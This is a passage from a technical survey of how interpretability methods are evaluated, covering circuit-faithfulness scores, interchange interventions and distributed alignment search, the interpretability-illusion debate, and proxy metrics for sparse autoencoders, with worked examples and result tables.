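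A larger circuit usually has higher faithfulness, so MIB measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With C(k) as the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C(k)) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C(k))| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how much circuits raise the likelihood of the right answer, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, so zero is best. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would be 1.5 and CMD would be 0.5. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits, on average, favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does, because they leave out components that make it less likely. The best method on one task reached a CPR of 3.2.

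Neither score gives much weight to small circuits. Suppose a method's circuits recover nothing up to 1% of the edges and everything from 2% upwards. Its CMD would be only about 0.01, even though the circuits that recover nothing are the smallest and the easiest for a person to understand. A method that recovers nothing until its circuits include more than half the network has a CMD of about 0.75, roughly the same as random circuits.

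*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight circuit methods. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods, and another dropped edges whose effect changed sign across resamples of the training data. The table compares these entries with the baselines. In the names task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". Mueller and colleagues used the InterpBench approach to train a network whose built-in circuit performs a version of this task.

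| Method | AUROC, built-in circuit | CMD, names, GPT-2 | CMD, names, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
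| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes (no ablation) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Competition: average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Competition: edges with a stable sign | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with steps between inputs best on average on both CPR and CMD. In the competition, averaging four methods gave the strongest CPR, and keeping edges with a stable sign gave especially strong CMD. The second approach had one bad result, a CMD of 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1, where several baselines scored below 0.15.

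The faithfulness ranking and the ground-truth ranking agree only partly. EAP-IG with steps between activations does well on both. Information flow routes match the best overall method on the built-in circuit, at 0.71, but are far behind on faithfulness. EAP with mean ablation does better than EAP with resampling on the built-in circuit but worse on all three CMD columns. The CMD test uses resampling, which favours circuits found the same way.

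Exact ablation has the oddest results, with nearly the best CMD on GPT-2 but an AUROC well below chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: they ran it on too few examples, and removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. The second seems more likely, because too few examples would normally pull an AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. However, this comparison includes only one built-in circuit, and the competition entries have no score on it.

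Gupta and colleagues regard InterpBench as a lower-bound test, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their own benchmark the same way. Plain EAP is a partial counterexample for InterpBench, because it did poorly on the 16 InterpBench networks but did well on Llama-3.1 in MIB, with a CMD of 0.01 on both the names task and arithmetic.

### What faithfulness depends on

The best-known circuit in a language model performs the names task in GPT-2. Its discoverers reported that it recovers 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in different ways. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score. Using resampled values instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating at every position in the sentence instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave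 scores below zero. The combination that best matches the discoverers' hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

The score also depends on whether you average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's preference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. On real prompts, some individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model has almost no preference. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if its preference is far too strong on some prompts and too weak on others.

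Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether the names circuit can both predict that a name comes next and choose the right one. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so it tests only the choice. Neither method is wrong, but their scores are not comparable. The seven published circuit studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed all used different procedures.

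Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, rather than only the edges that the discovery method selected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed test, more than one circuit may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 536 interpretations per circuit that were consistent with its activations.

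The median number of readings grew with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one reading. The problem also appeared outside logic gates. The last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts are partly due to how easy the test is to pass. XOR has only four possible inputs, and a working circuit can remain valid after a useless neuron is added, so many of the 85 may overlap heavily. The number of readings fell when Méloux and colleagues trained a network on up to four functions at once. They also leave open whether uniqueness matters, since any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

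Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy the word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text. ACDC found different circuits for rare and common words, and repeated runs on words of similar frequency also produced different circuits. These differences may not reflect separate mechanisms, because edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

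To check that their tests could detect separate mechanisms, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six of the transformers used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The many circuits in Pythia therefore seem to be variants of one mechanism, which makes that result more reassuring than the XOR counts.

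Noisy measurements can also make a circuit unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) computed the exact effect of ablating each edge of GPT-2 on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

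They then resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The average was 0.56, which means two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, which means sharing about 89% of edges, again for circuits of equal size.

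Changing the method's settings had a larger effect, with overlaps as low as 0.07 in a version of Llama-3.2. In that case, a circuit of nine edges and one of six shared a single edge. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so this result shows only that two poor circuits can differ. An overlap of 0.09 on another task is stronger evidence that two good circuits can differ, because both disagreed with the model on only about 20% of inputs. However, these circuits had 10 and 28 edges, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller.

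### Whether a higher score is progress

Zach Furman argued on the forum LessWrong (*All of Zach Furman's Comments + Replies*) that interpretability researchers should not borrow the habits of a field with good benchmarks. Furman's reasoning was that researchers trying to make models more capable can quickly rule out bad ideas using a public score, but interpretability has no score that shows whether someone has understood a network. Thomas Kwa, who worked on InterpBench, replied that researchers could require methods to succeed on networks with known ground truth, and that gradually improving those networks could bring progress.

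Furman agreed that this was valuable but pointed to the tradeoff between realism and certainty about what a network has learned. In this view, such benchmarks are useful, but raising the score shouldn't be the only goal.

The small gradients in InterpBench may be an example of lost realism. A method designed to cope with them might rank higher without working any better on ordinary models. Evidence also supports Kwa's side of the argument, because researchers needed networks with known circuits to show that some apparent failures of discovery methods came from mismatched labels.

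### Explaining the components

Finding the right edges does not show what the components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* gives an AI agent a known circuit from InterpBench and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs. The agent observes each component's activations, proposes a role for it and tests that hypothesis with an intervention, trying up to three hypotheses per component. It then gives each component one of five role labels and a written description, and infers the task of the whole circuit. Two language models grade the written answers, and the lower grade is used.

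| Model behind the agent | Correct role labels | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role labels are fairly easy to guess. "Mapper" is the right label for 72 of the 163 components, so always choosing it would score 0.44. The label counts also suggest that all 43 attention heads are either "aggregators" or "routers", and that the other three labels are used only for MLPs. If so, calling every attention head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper would score 0.64 without any experiment, close to Qwen's 0.67.

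The task description has a similar weakness, because the agent sees examples of the task. On 31 circuits, the coding agent Claude Code, free to choose its own approach, described the task as accurately as the structured agent running on the same model. Yet it intervened on the network in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and never loaded the network in 4. Descriptions of individual components are a better test of whether an agent has understood the mechanism, and the best score on these was only 0.59.

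The stronger models rarely had trouble coming up with hypotheses, and human raters found that nearly all of their hypotheses followed from the agent's observations. Testing the hypotheses was harder. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but its code often failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests were less thorough.

The agents also tried to explain ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Some of these components seem to carry the answer, but ablating them has little effect on the output. The researchers used their own interventions to work out reference roles for the components. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's 10 descriptions correct and 6 of GPT-5.4's. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the built-in circuits, got only one right because it often took a component's correlation with the answer as proof that the component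 produced it.

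## Finding a known variable by swapping its value

Most networks do not come from a compiler, but researchers can still write down the program they think a network follows and test whether it does. Such a program is a *causal model*, a short list of variables, each computed from earlier ones. Researchers can work out what the program would output if one of its variables had a different value, and they use these outputs as the ground truth for the test. The outputs show only how the network would behave if it had the variable, not that it has it.

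Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher hypothesizes that it first computes a + b and then adds c. The researcher runs the network on a source input, 4 + 6 + 8, records the activation at the supposed location of a + b, and copies it into a run on a base input, 1 + 2 + 3. In the causal model, the copied sum is 10 and c is still 3, so the answer should be 13.

| What the location holds | Answer after the swap |
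|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |
| a | 9 |
| b | 10 |
| c | 11 |
| a + b | 13 |
| The total | 18 |

An answer of 13 is evidence against the other rows, but it does not prove that the network has added a and b, because a location that held 4 and 6 separately would produce the same answer.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the result of repeating this test on many pairs of inputs:

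accuracy = (pairs on which the network's answer after the swap matches the causal model's) / (all pairs).

The null baseline depends on which pairs are used. If the causal model's output changes in only half of them, an intervention that does nothing scores 50%.

### Learning which directions to swap

Variables rarely have dedicated neurons. Let s stand for a + b, and suppose one neuron holds s + c and another holds s − c. Their values are (6, 0) on the base input and (18, 2) on the source input. Copying only the first neuron's value from the source gives (18, 0), which corresponds to s = 9 and c = 9. Copying only the second gives (6, 2), which corresponds to s = 4 and c = 2. Both swaps change c as well as s.

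Swapping along the diagonal gives the result the hypothesis requires. The average of the two neurons is s, so the swap changes that average from 3 to 10 and leaves their difference unchanged. The result is (13, 7), which corresponds to s = 10 and c = 3.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) learns such directions. It replaces the base activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** + VVᵀ(**h**_source − **h**),

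where the columns of V are k perpendicular vectors of length 1. The researcher chooses k and the layer, freezes the network and adjusts V by gradient descent until the network's answers after the swap match the causal model's as closely as possible. DAS therefore trains on the same quantity that interchange intervention accuracy measures, and only new pairs of inputs make the test a fair one.

### Changing a city's country but not its language

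A swap that changes the right variable may also change others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested for this using facts that the language model Llama2-7B can recall about 3,552 cities and four other kinds of entity, such as Nobel laureates and verbs. For a city, these facts are its country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

To test a proposed country feature, a researcher can run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and copy the feature into a run on a prompt about Paris. If the prompt asks for the country, the answer should change from France to Japan. If it asks what people in Paris speak, the answer should still be French. RAVEL has three scores:

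- *Cause* is the share of country prompts on which the answer changes to the other city's country.
- *Iso* (isolation) is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays correct, averaged over the other attributes.
- *Disentangle* is the average of Cause and Iso.

Because Iso is an average, it can hide the most important failure, which is a swap that usually changes one other attribute. Suppose a country swap works on 80% of country prompts and preserves four of the five other attributes 90% of the time each, but preserves the fifth, language, only 40% of the time. Iso is then (4 × 90 + 40) / 5 = 80%, and Disentangle is also 80%, even though the swap usually changes the language.

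Huang and colleagues tested each method on entities that it had not seen in training and, separately, on new wordings of the prompts.

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | Disentangle, new entities | Disentangle, new wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Swaps everything | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | Directions of greatest variance, selected with a probe | 39.5% | 39.1% |
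| Sparse autoencoder | Latents, selected with a probe | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Directions whose removal stops a probe from reading the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Learned mask | Neurons, selected by the effect of swapping them | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | Directions, learned from the effect of swapping them | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task mask | As the mask, but also trained to preserve other attributes | 53.7% | 53.9% |
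| Multi-task DAS | As DAS, but also trained to preserve other attributes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

An intervention that does nothing would have a Cause score of about zero, but its Iso score would be 100% if the model answered every prompt correctly beforehand. Its Disentangle score would then be about 50%. The autoencoder scores below that, and the best method scores only 10 to 16 points above it.

The autoencoder had two disadvantages besides the quality of its latents. It does not rebuild activations exactly, so swapping a latent also introduces reconstruction error. A probe selected its latents by how well they predict an attribute, whereas the mask and DAS were trained directly on the effect of swaps.

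Some attributes were hard to separate with any method. Country and language tended to change together, as did latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. The same pairs were hard to separate with all five supervised methods, despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model. Llama2 may, for example, derive a city's language partly from its country. If so, no method could get a perfect score, and a method that accurately showed the connection would lose points for it.

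Training on both goals helped with other pairs. Swapping the continent directions that DAS found also changed the timezone 62% of the time, while multi-task DAS largely avoided such side effects. The country became easier to change separately toward the middle of the network, with Iso rising from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of 32.

### Variables in MIB

MIB has a circuit track, which scores sets of edges, and a track for single variables. For the single-variable track, Mueller and colleagues used three RAVEL attributes and variables from multiple-choice questions, addition and the names task. They kept only examples that the model answers correctly without a swap.

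The multiple-choice test shows how a well-chosen pair of inputs distinguishes two variables. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the right answer, then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base question has options A, B, C and D, with the fourth correct, and the source question has options Q, R, S and T, with the second correct. Replacing the base question's position with the source's should make the model answer B, while replacing the letter should make it answer R.

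In the addition test, the variable to find is the carried 1. The causal model carries a 1 in 17 + 25, because the ones digits add up to more than 9, but not in 30 + 47. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 42 to 32.

The table shows interchange intervention accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. A mask trained on the effect of swaps selects which neurons, principal components or latents to swap, so the autoencoder no longer depends on a probe to select its latents.

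| Method | Country, Gemma-2 | Country, Llama-3.1 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 57 (67) | 58 (64) | 77 (91) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Mask on neurons | 53 (65) | 53 (59) | 66 (73) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Mask on principal components | 47 (53) | 48 (54) | 53 (74) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| Mask on autoencoder latents | 49 (56) | 50 (57) | 58 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
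| Whole activation | 49 (57) | 47 (53) | 46 (68) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on most variables, and autoencoder latents were generally no better than raw neurons. The mask gives both the same supervision, so this comparison is fairer than RAVEL's original one. The autoencoders still have reconstruction error, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the latents themselves.

On the carry, a method that changes nothing would score about 25%, because the answer must change in about 75% of the pairs (all of one half and about half of the other). Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma-2's results as chance. They suggest that its results differ from Llama-3.1's because Llama-3.1 processes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma-2 processes it digit by digit. A low score does not show whether the models lack a carry variable or store it in a form that these methods cannot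 find.

High scores at a single layer also need careful interpretation, because swapping the whole activation at a late layer can transfer the finished answer without separating it from any other variable. In Gemma-2, swapping the whole activation transferred the answer letter with 100% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 97% for DAS. Averaged over layers, DAS scored 95% and the whole-activation swap scored 61%.

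Because DAS learns its directions from the causal model, Mueller and colleagues treat it as a reference level for methods that learn features without labels. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) took a similar approach in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. For the names task in GPT-2, they built a supervised dictionary of features from labelled properties of the sentences. They first checked that this dictionary approximates and controls the model's computation well, then compared autoencoders with it.

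The autoencoders found interpretable features for the task but controlled the model less well than the supervised dictionary did. Some causally relevant properties were missing because slightly stronger ones overshadowed them, and some yes-or-no properties were split across many latents. The supervised dictionary shows that better features for the task exist, so an autoencoder's failure can't be blamed on the task.

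### A swap that opens a dormant pathway

A high score can also be misleading. In the two-neuron example, suppose the later layers read only the first neuron, which holds s + c. The network has then already computed the total, and the later layers don't use s. The diagonal swap still changes the first neuron to 13, but it relies on the second neuron, which has no effect on the answer.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a more extreme case, where the swap works through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Its smallest example has three hidden units. On an input x, their values are (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit matches the input but has no effect on the output. Only the third carries x to the output, because the second, which could also affect it, is always zero.

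With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the diagonal between the first two units adds 2 to each, because their average is 0.5 on the base input and 2.5 on the source input. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap gives the right output for every pair of inputs, although the third unit, which normally carries the signal, does not change.

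Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the names task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the order of the two names, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to choose a name. Earlier circuit work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8, but the researchers used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in that MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons. The MLP's output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation cannot affect anything later.

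They compared this direction with one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every component adds its output. In the table, a fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
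| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, only the part that the name-choosing heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the effect, although it should have made no difference if the direction carried the signal in ordinary runs. Swapping the whole MLP did not help. The direction in the residual stream passed the equivalent tests. Its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the name-choosing heads was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

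The swap changed only 4.2% of answers, so interchange intervention accuracy alone would have raised little concern about the MLP. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a signal, so three such shifts together would change the answer. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, swapping along single directions in an MLP did change answers, such as making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This effect also disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction.

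This may explain why fact editing, in which an engineer replaces a fact by making a small change to one MLP's weights, can work in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of middle layers, such an edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention along one direction. These interventions had almost no effect without the disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway.

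### Whether the pathway is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under the proposed definition, and that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

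The three-unit network shows why the definition is open to challenge. The signal a direction carries can be measured by multiplying how strongly the input drives it by how strongly it affects the output. This product is 1 × 1 = 1 for the third unit and (1/√2) × √2 = 1 for the diagonal. Someone who chose the diagonal as one axis could rotate the other two so that one receives the input but doesn't affect the output, while the other affects the output but never receives the input. The diagonal would then look like the real pathway. Makelov and colleagues accept this and say that the distinction in their toy network is only for exposition.

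Makelov and colleagues argue that it is not arbitrary in GPT-2. A comparable rotation there would have to mix an MLP's hidden neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it, which are separate parts of the architecture. Another description is that the MLP contains two pathways that both carry the name order and normally cancel each other. They think this is possible in a particular layer but implausible in general, because by their argument every MLP between two communicating components would have such a pair.

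Much of the disagreement is about what the swap is meant to show. It shows that changing this direction changes the model's behaviour, which may be enough for someone who wants to control the model, but it doesn't show that the direction carries the information in ordinary runs. The comparison with the whole-MLP swap is more direct evidence on that question, and it is evidence against the MLP carrying the information.

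### Maps that fit any algorithm

DAS assumes that a variable occupies a flat subspace. A researcher who doubts this can first pass the activation through a reversible nonlinear function, swap some of the resulting coordinates and then reverse the function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof makes five assumptions:

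- The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one.
- Different inputs have different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

This construction is close to a lookup table. Since each activation identifies its input, a function can relabel activations arbitrarily. After a swap in the addition example, the coordinates might stand for "s = 10, c = 3". The function only has to map this combination to an activation from which the remaining layers output 13. There are infinitely many such activations, so each combination can have its own, which keeps the function reversible. The construction works whether or not the network computed s.

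The proof does not show that training can find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia models. They used the names task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or second of the pair. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every checkpoint of the 410-million-parameter model, including the one with random weights. The model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. Nonlinear maps also aligned the algorithm with smaller models that never learn the task.

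The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. On a small network that compares pairs of vectors, linear maps could no longer locate the algorithm's variables in the third layer. Nonlinear maps found them equally well in every layer, and so gave no information about where the network stores them.

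Nonlinear maps nevertheless did well in the 2025 competition on MIB. Arad and colleagues report that the only team in the variable track submitted two extensions of DAS, one that adds a small neural network and a tanh squashing function, and one that adds only the tanh. The table gives accuracies averaged over layers.

| Method | Continent, Llama-3.1 | Country, Llama-3.1 | Language, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Llama-3.1 | Answer position, Qwen-2.5 |
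|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 | 78 |
| DAS with tanh | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 | 78 |
| DAS with small network and tanh | 83 | 70 | 72 | – | 81 |

The gains on city attributes are large, but their cause is unclear. The two maps performed about equally well, whereas the more flexible one should have had an advantage if the maps were inventing variables. The tanh version also brought no improvement on the carry, so it cannot fit just any hypothesis. Arad and colleagues say that the small network operates only during training, so the improvement may come from easier training rather than from a nonlinear variable in the model. They cite the result by Sutter and colleagues and ask for more controls before concluding that these features belong to the model.

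### New inputs, linear maps and untrained networks

The perfect score on the untrained Pythia model depended on names that appeared in both the training and the test sentences, although the test sentences themselves were new. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well. New inputs can therefore expose a map that has memorised its examples, provided that they change what the map memorised, which in this case was the names.

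Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. The effect persisted, so the new inputs did not reveal the dormant pathway. The pathway depends on the network's weights and on how activations vary with the order of the names, both of which stay the same when the names change.

A network with a known algorithm provides a harder test. Sutter and colleagues used the fact that

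(A and B) or (B and C) = B and (A or C),

where A, B and C each record whether two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes "A and B" and "B and C" as its intermediate variables, and the other computes B and "A or C". The researchers trained one network to hold the first pair of variables in its second layer and another to hold the second pair. They then searched that layer for both pairs.

| Variables the network was trained to hold | Map | Accuracy for the right algorithm | Accuracy for the wrong algorithm |
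|---|---|---|---|
| "A and B", "B and C" | Linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| B, "A or C" | Linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| Either pair | Nonlinear | about 100% | nearly 100% |

Only the linear maps distinguished the right algorithm from the wrong one. The nonlinear maps succeeded on newly sampled vectors, so they had generalized, but they matched the wrong algorithm about as well as the right one. Passing a test on new inputs therefore does not prove that a network uses the proposed variables.

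Restricting the map to linear functions rules out variables that a network stores in some other way, such as the colour of a disc in Othello-GPT. It also doesn't prevent the problem of dormant pathways, which Makelov and colleagues found with linear swaps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy on the names task, which Sutter and colleagues take as a sign that even these maps may learn part of the task themselves.

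As a control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's layer-8 MLP with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect than before. A strong effect from a direction in that MLP is therefore no evidence that the MLP has learned the order of the names. The same control would be useful for the competition entries. If their maps could separate country from language in a Llama model with random weights, their gains would be little evidence of how the trained model represents the two.

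A lower score on the untrained network is harder to interpret. In the task with A, B and C, nonlinear maps often scored above 80% on untrained networks and close to 100% on trained ones. Scores improved for both algorithms, including the one the network had not been trained to use. The improvement shows that training changed something relevant to the task, but it doesn't show which variables the network computes.

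The 65% and 75% scores for the wrong algorithms also help interpret MIB's scores. Doing nothing would score about 50% on that task and on MIB's version of RAVEL. Some success with the wrong algorithm is expected because the two algorithms are closely related. Still, DAS reached only 64% for the country variable at its best layer in Llama-3.1, and a linear map can score at least that high for variables that a network was not trained to hold.

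## Benchmarks without ground truth and reading by eye, checked against known answers

Nobody knows the true features of an ordinary language model, so researchers cannot compute an MCC or a ground-truth F1 for a sparse autoencoder trained on one. They rely on *proxy metrics*, scores they hope track the quality they care about, and on *qualitative inspection*, which usually means reading the texts that most activate a latent and judging whether they have something in common. Researchers can check both practices against cases with known answers, including autoencoders trained on planted features and networks that have learned nothing.

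### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench is the standard collection of proxy metrics for sparse autoencoders. Besides reconstruction, it includes six tests of general quality.

| Metric | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Find the k latents most informative about a concept, such as whether a text is in French, and train a probe on those alone. The score is the probe's accuracy. |
| Sae-probes | The same test on 113 datasets instead of 5, with more careful fitting of the probe |
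| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Remove the N latents most associated with an unwanted attribute, and measure how much less a biased probe depends on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Remove the N latents that matter most to the probe for one class, and compare the damage with that to probes for other classes |
| Automated interpretability | One language model describes a latent from texts that activate it, and another uses the description to predict which new texts activate it |
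| RAVEL | Change one attribute of an entity through the latents without changing the others |

For SCR, suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and everyone else is a woman. A probe for "doctor" may then detect gender instead, and reach only 60% accuracy on balanced data, where a probe trained on balanced data reaches 90%. If removing ten gender latents raises the biased probe's accuracy to 75%, it closes half the gap, so SCR is 0.5. For TPP, suppose that removing ten latents lowers the "doctor" probe's accuracy by 12 points and that of the probes for other professions by 2 points on average. TPP is then 0.10. The standard number of latents removed, N, is 10 for both metrics, though SAEBench reports results for N up to 500.

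### Proxy metrics on autoencoders of known quality

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin, who co-wrote SynthSAEBench, trained 35 autoencoders on that benchmark's planted features, using five designs, each at seven values of L0, and included the perfect control described earlier. Chanin then rebuilt three of the proxy metrics, replacing concepts such as "doctor" with planted features. The test left out automated interpretability, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

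The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the MCC. The correlation is 1 if both rank the autoencoders in the same order, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

| Metric | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
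| TPP, on features too rare for the autoencoder to track | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing follows true quality fairly well, but its scores saturate near the maximum. With 16 latents, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. This may be partly because the test sets contain equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature, which makes false alarms look rarer than they are. For example, if a feature is present in 1% of ordinary inputs, and a latent fires on all of these and on 1% of the rest, the latent classifies 99.5% of inputs correctly on a balanced test set. On ordinary inputs, about half its firings are false alarms, and its F1 is 0.67.

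At its standard setting, TPP has no correlation with the MCC and a negative correlation with the F1 (−0.69). Removing more latents improves the correlation with the MCC, but it is then even higher on features that the autoencoder should not represent. TPP therefore does not measure how well the autoencoder has found the features under test.

SCR correlates with the MCC at its standard setting, but it ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is probably because a perfect autoencoder needs only one latent per attribute, so the other nine latents that the test removes carry other information, possibly about the attribute the probe is supposed to detect. An autoencoder that spreads the attribute over ten latents loses less of this other information. This would also explain why better autoencoders score worse when the test removes 500 latents. On variants of the synthetic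 data, the correlation between SCR and the MCC at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

### Noise between runs and during training

A metric can track quality on average and still be too noisy to compare two autoencoders. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on one public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. The autoencoder was the same each time, so all the variation in a score is noise. If two autoencoders are measured once each, their scores must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation across the five runs to be significantly different at the usual 5% level.

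| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL (Disentangle) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
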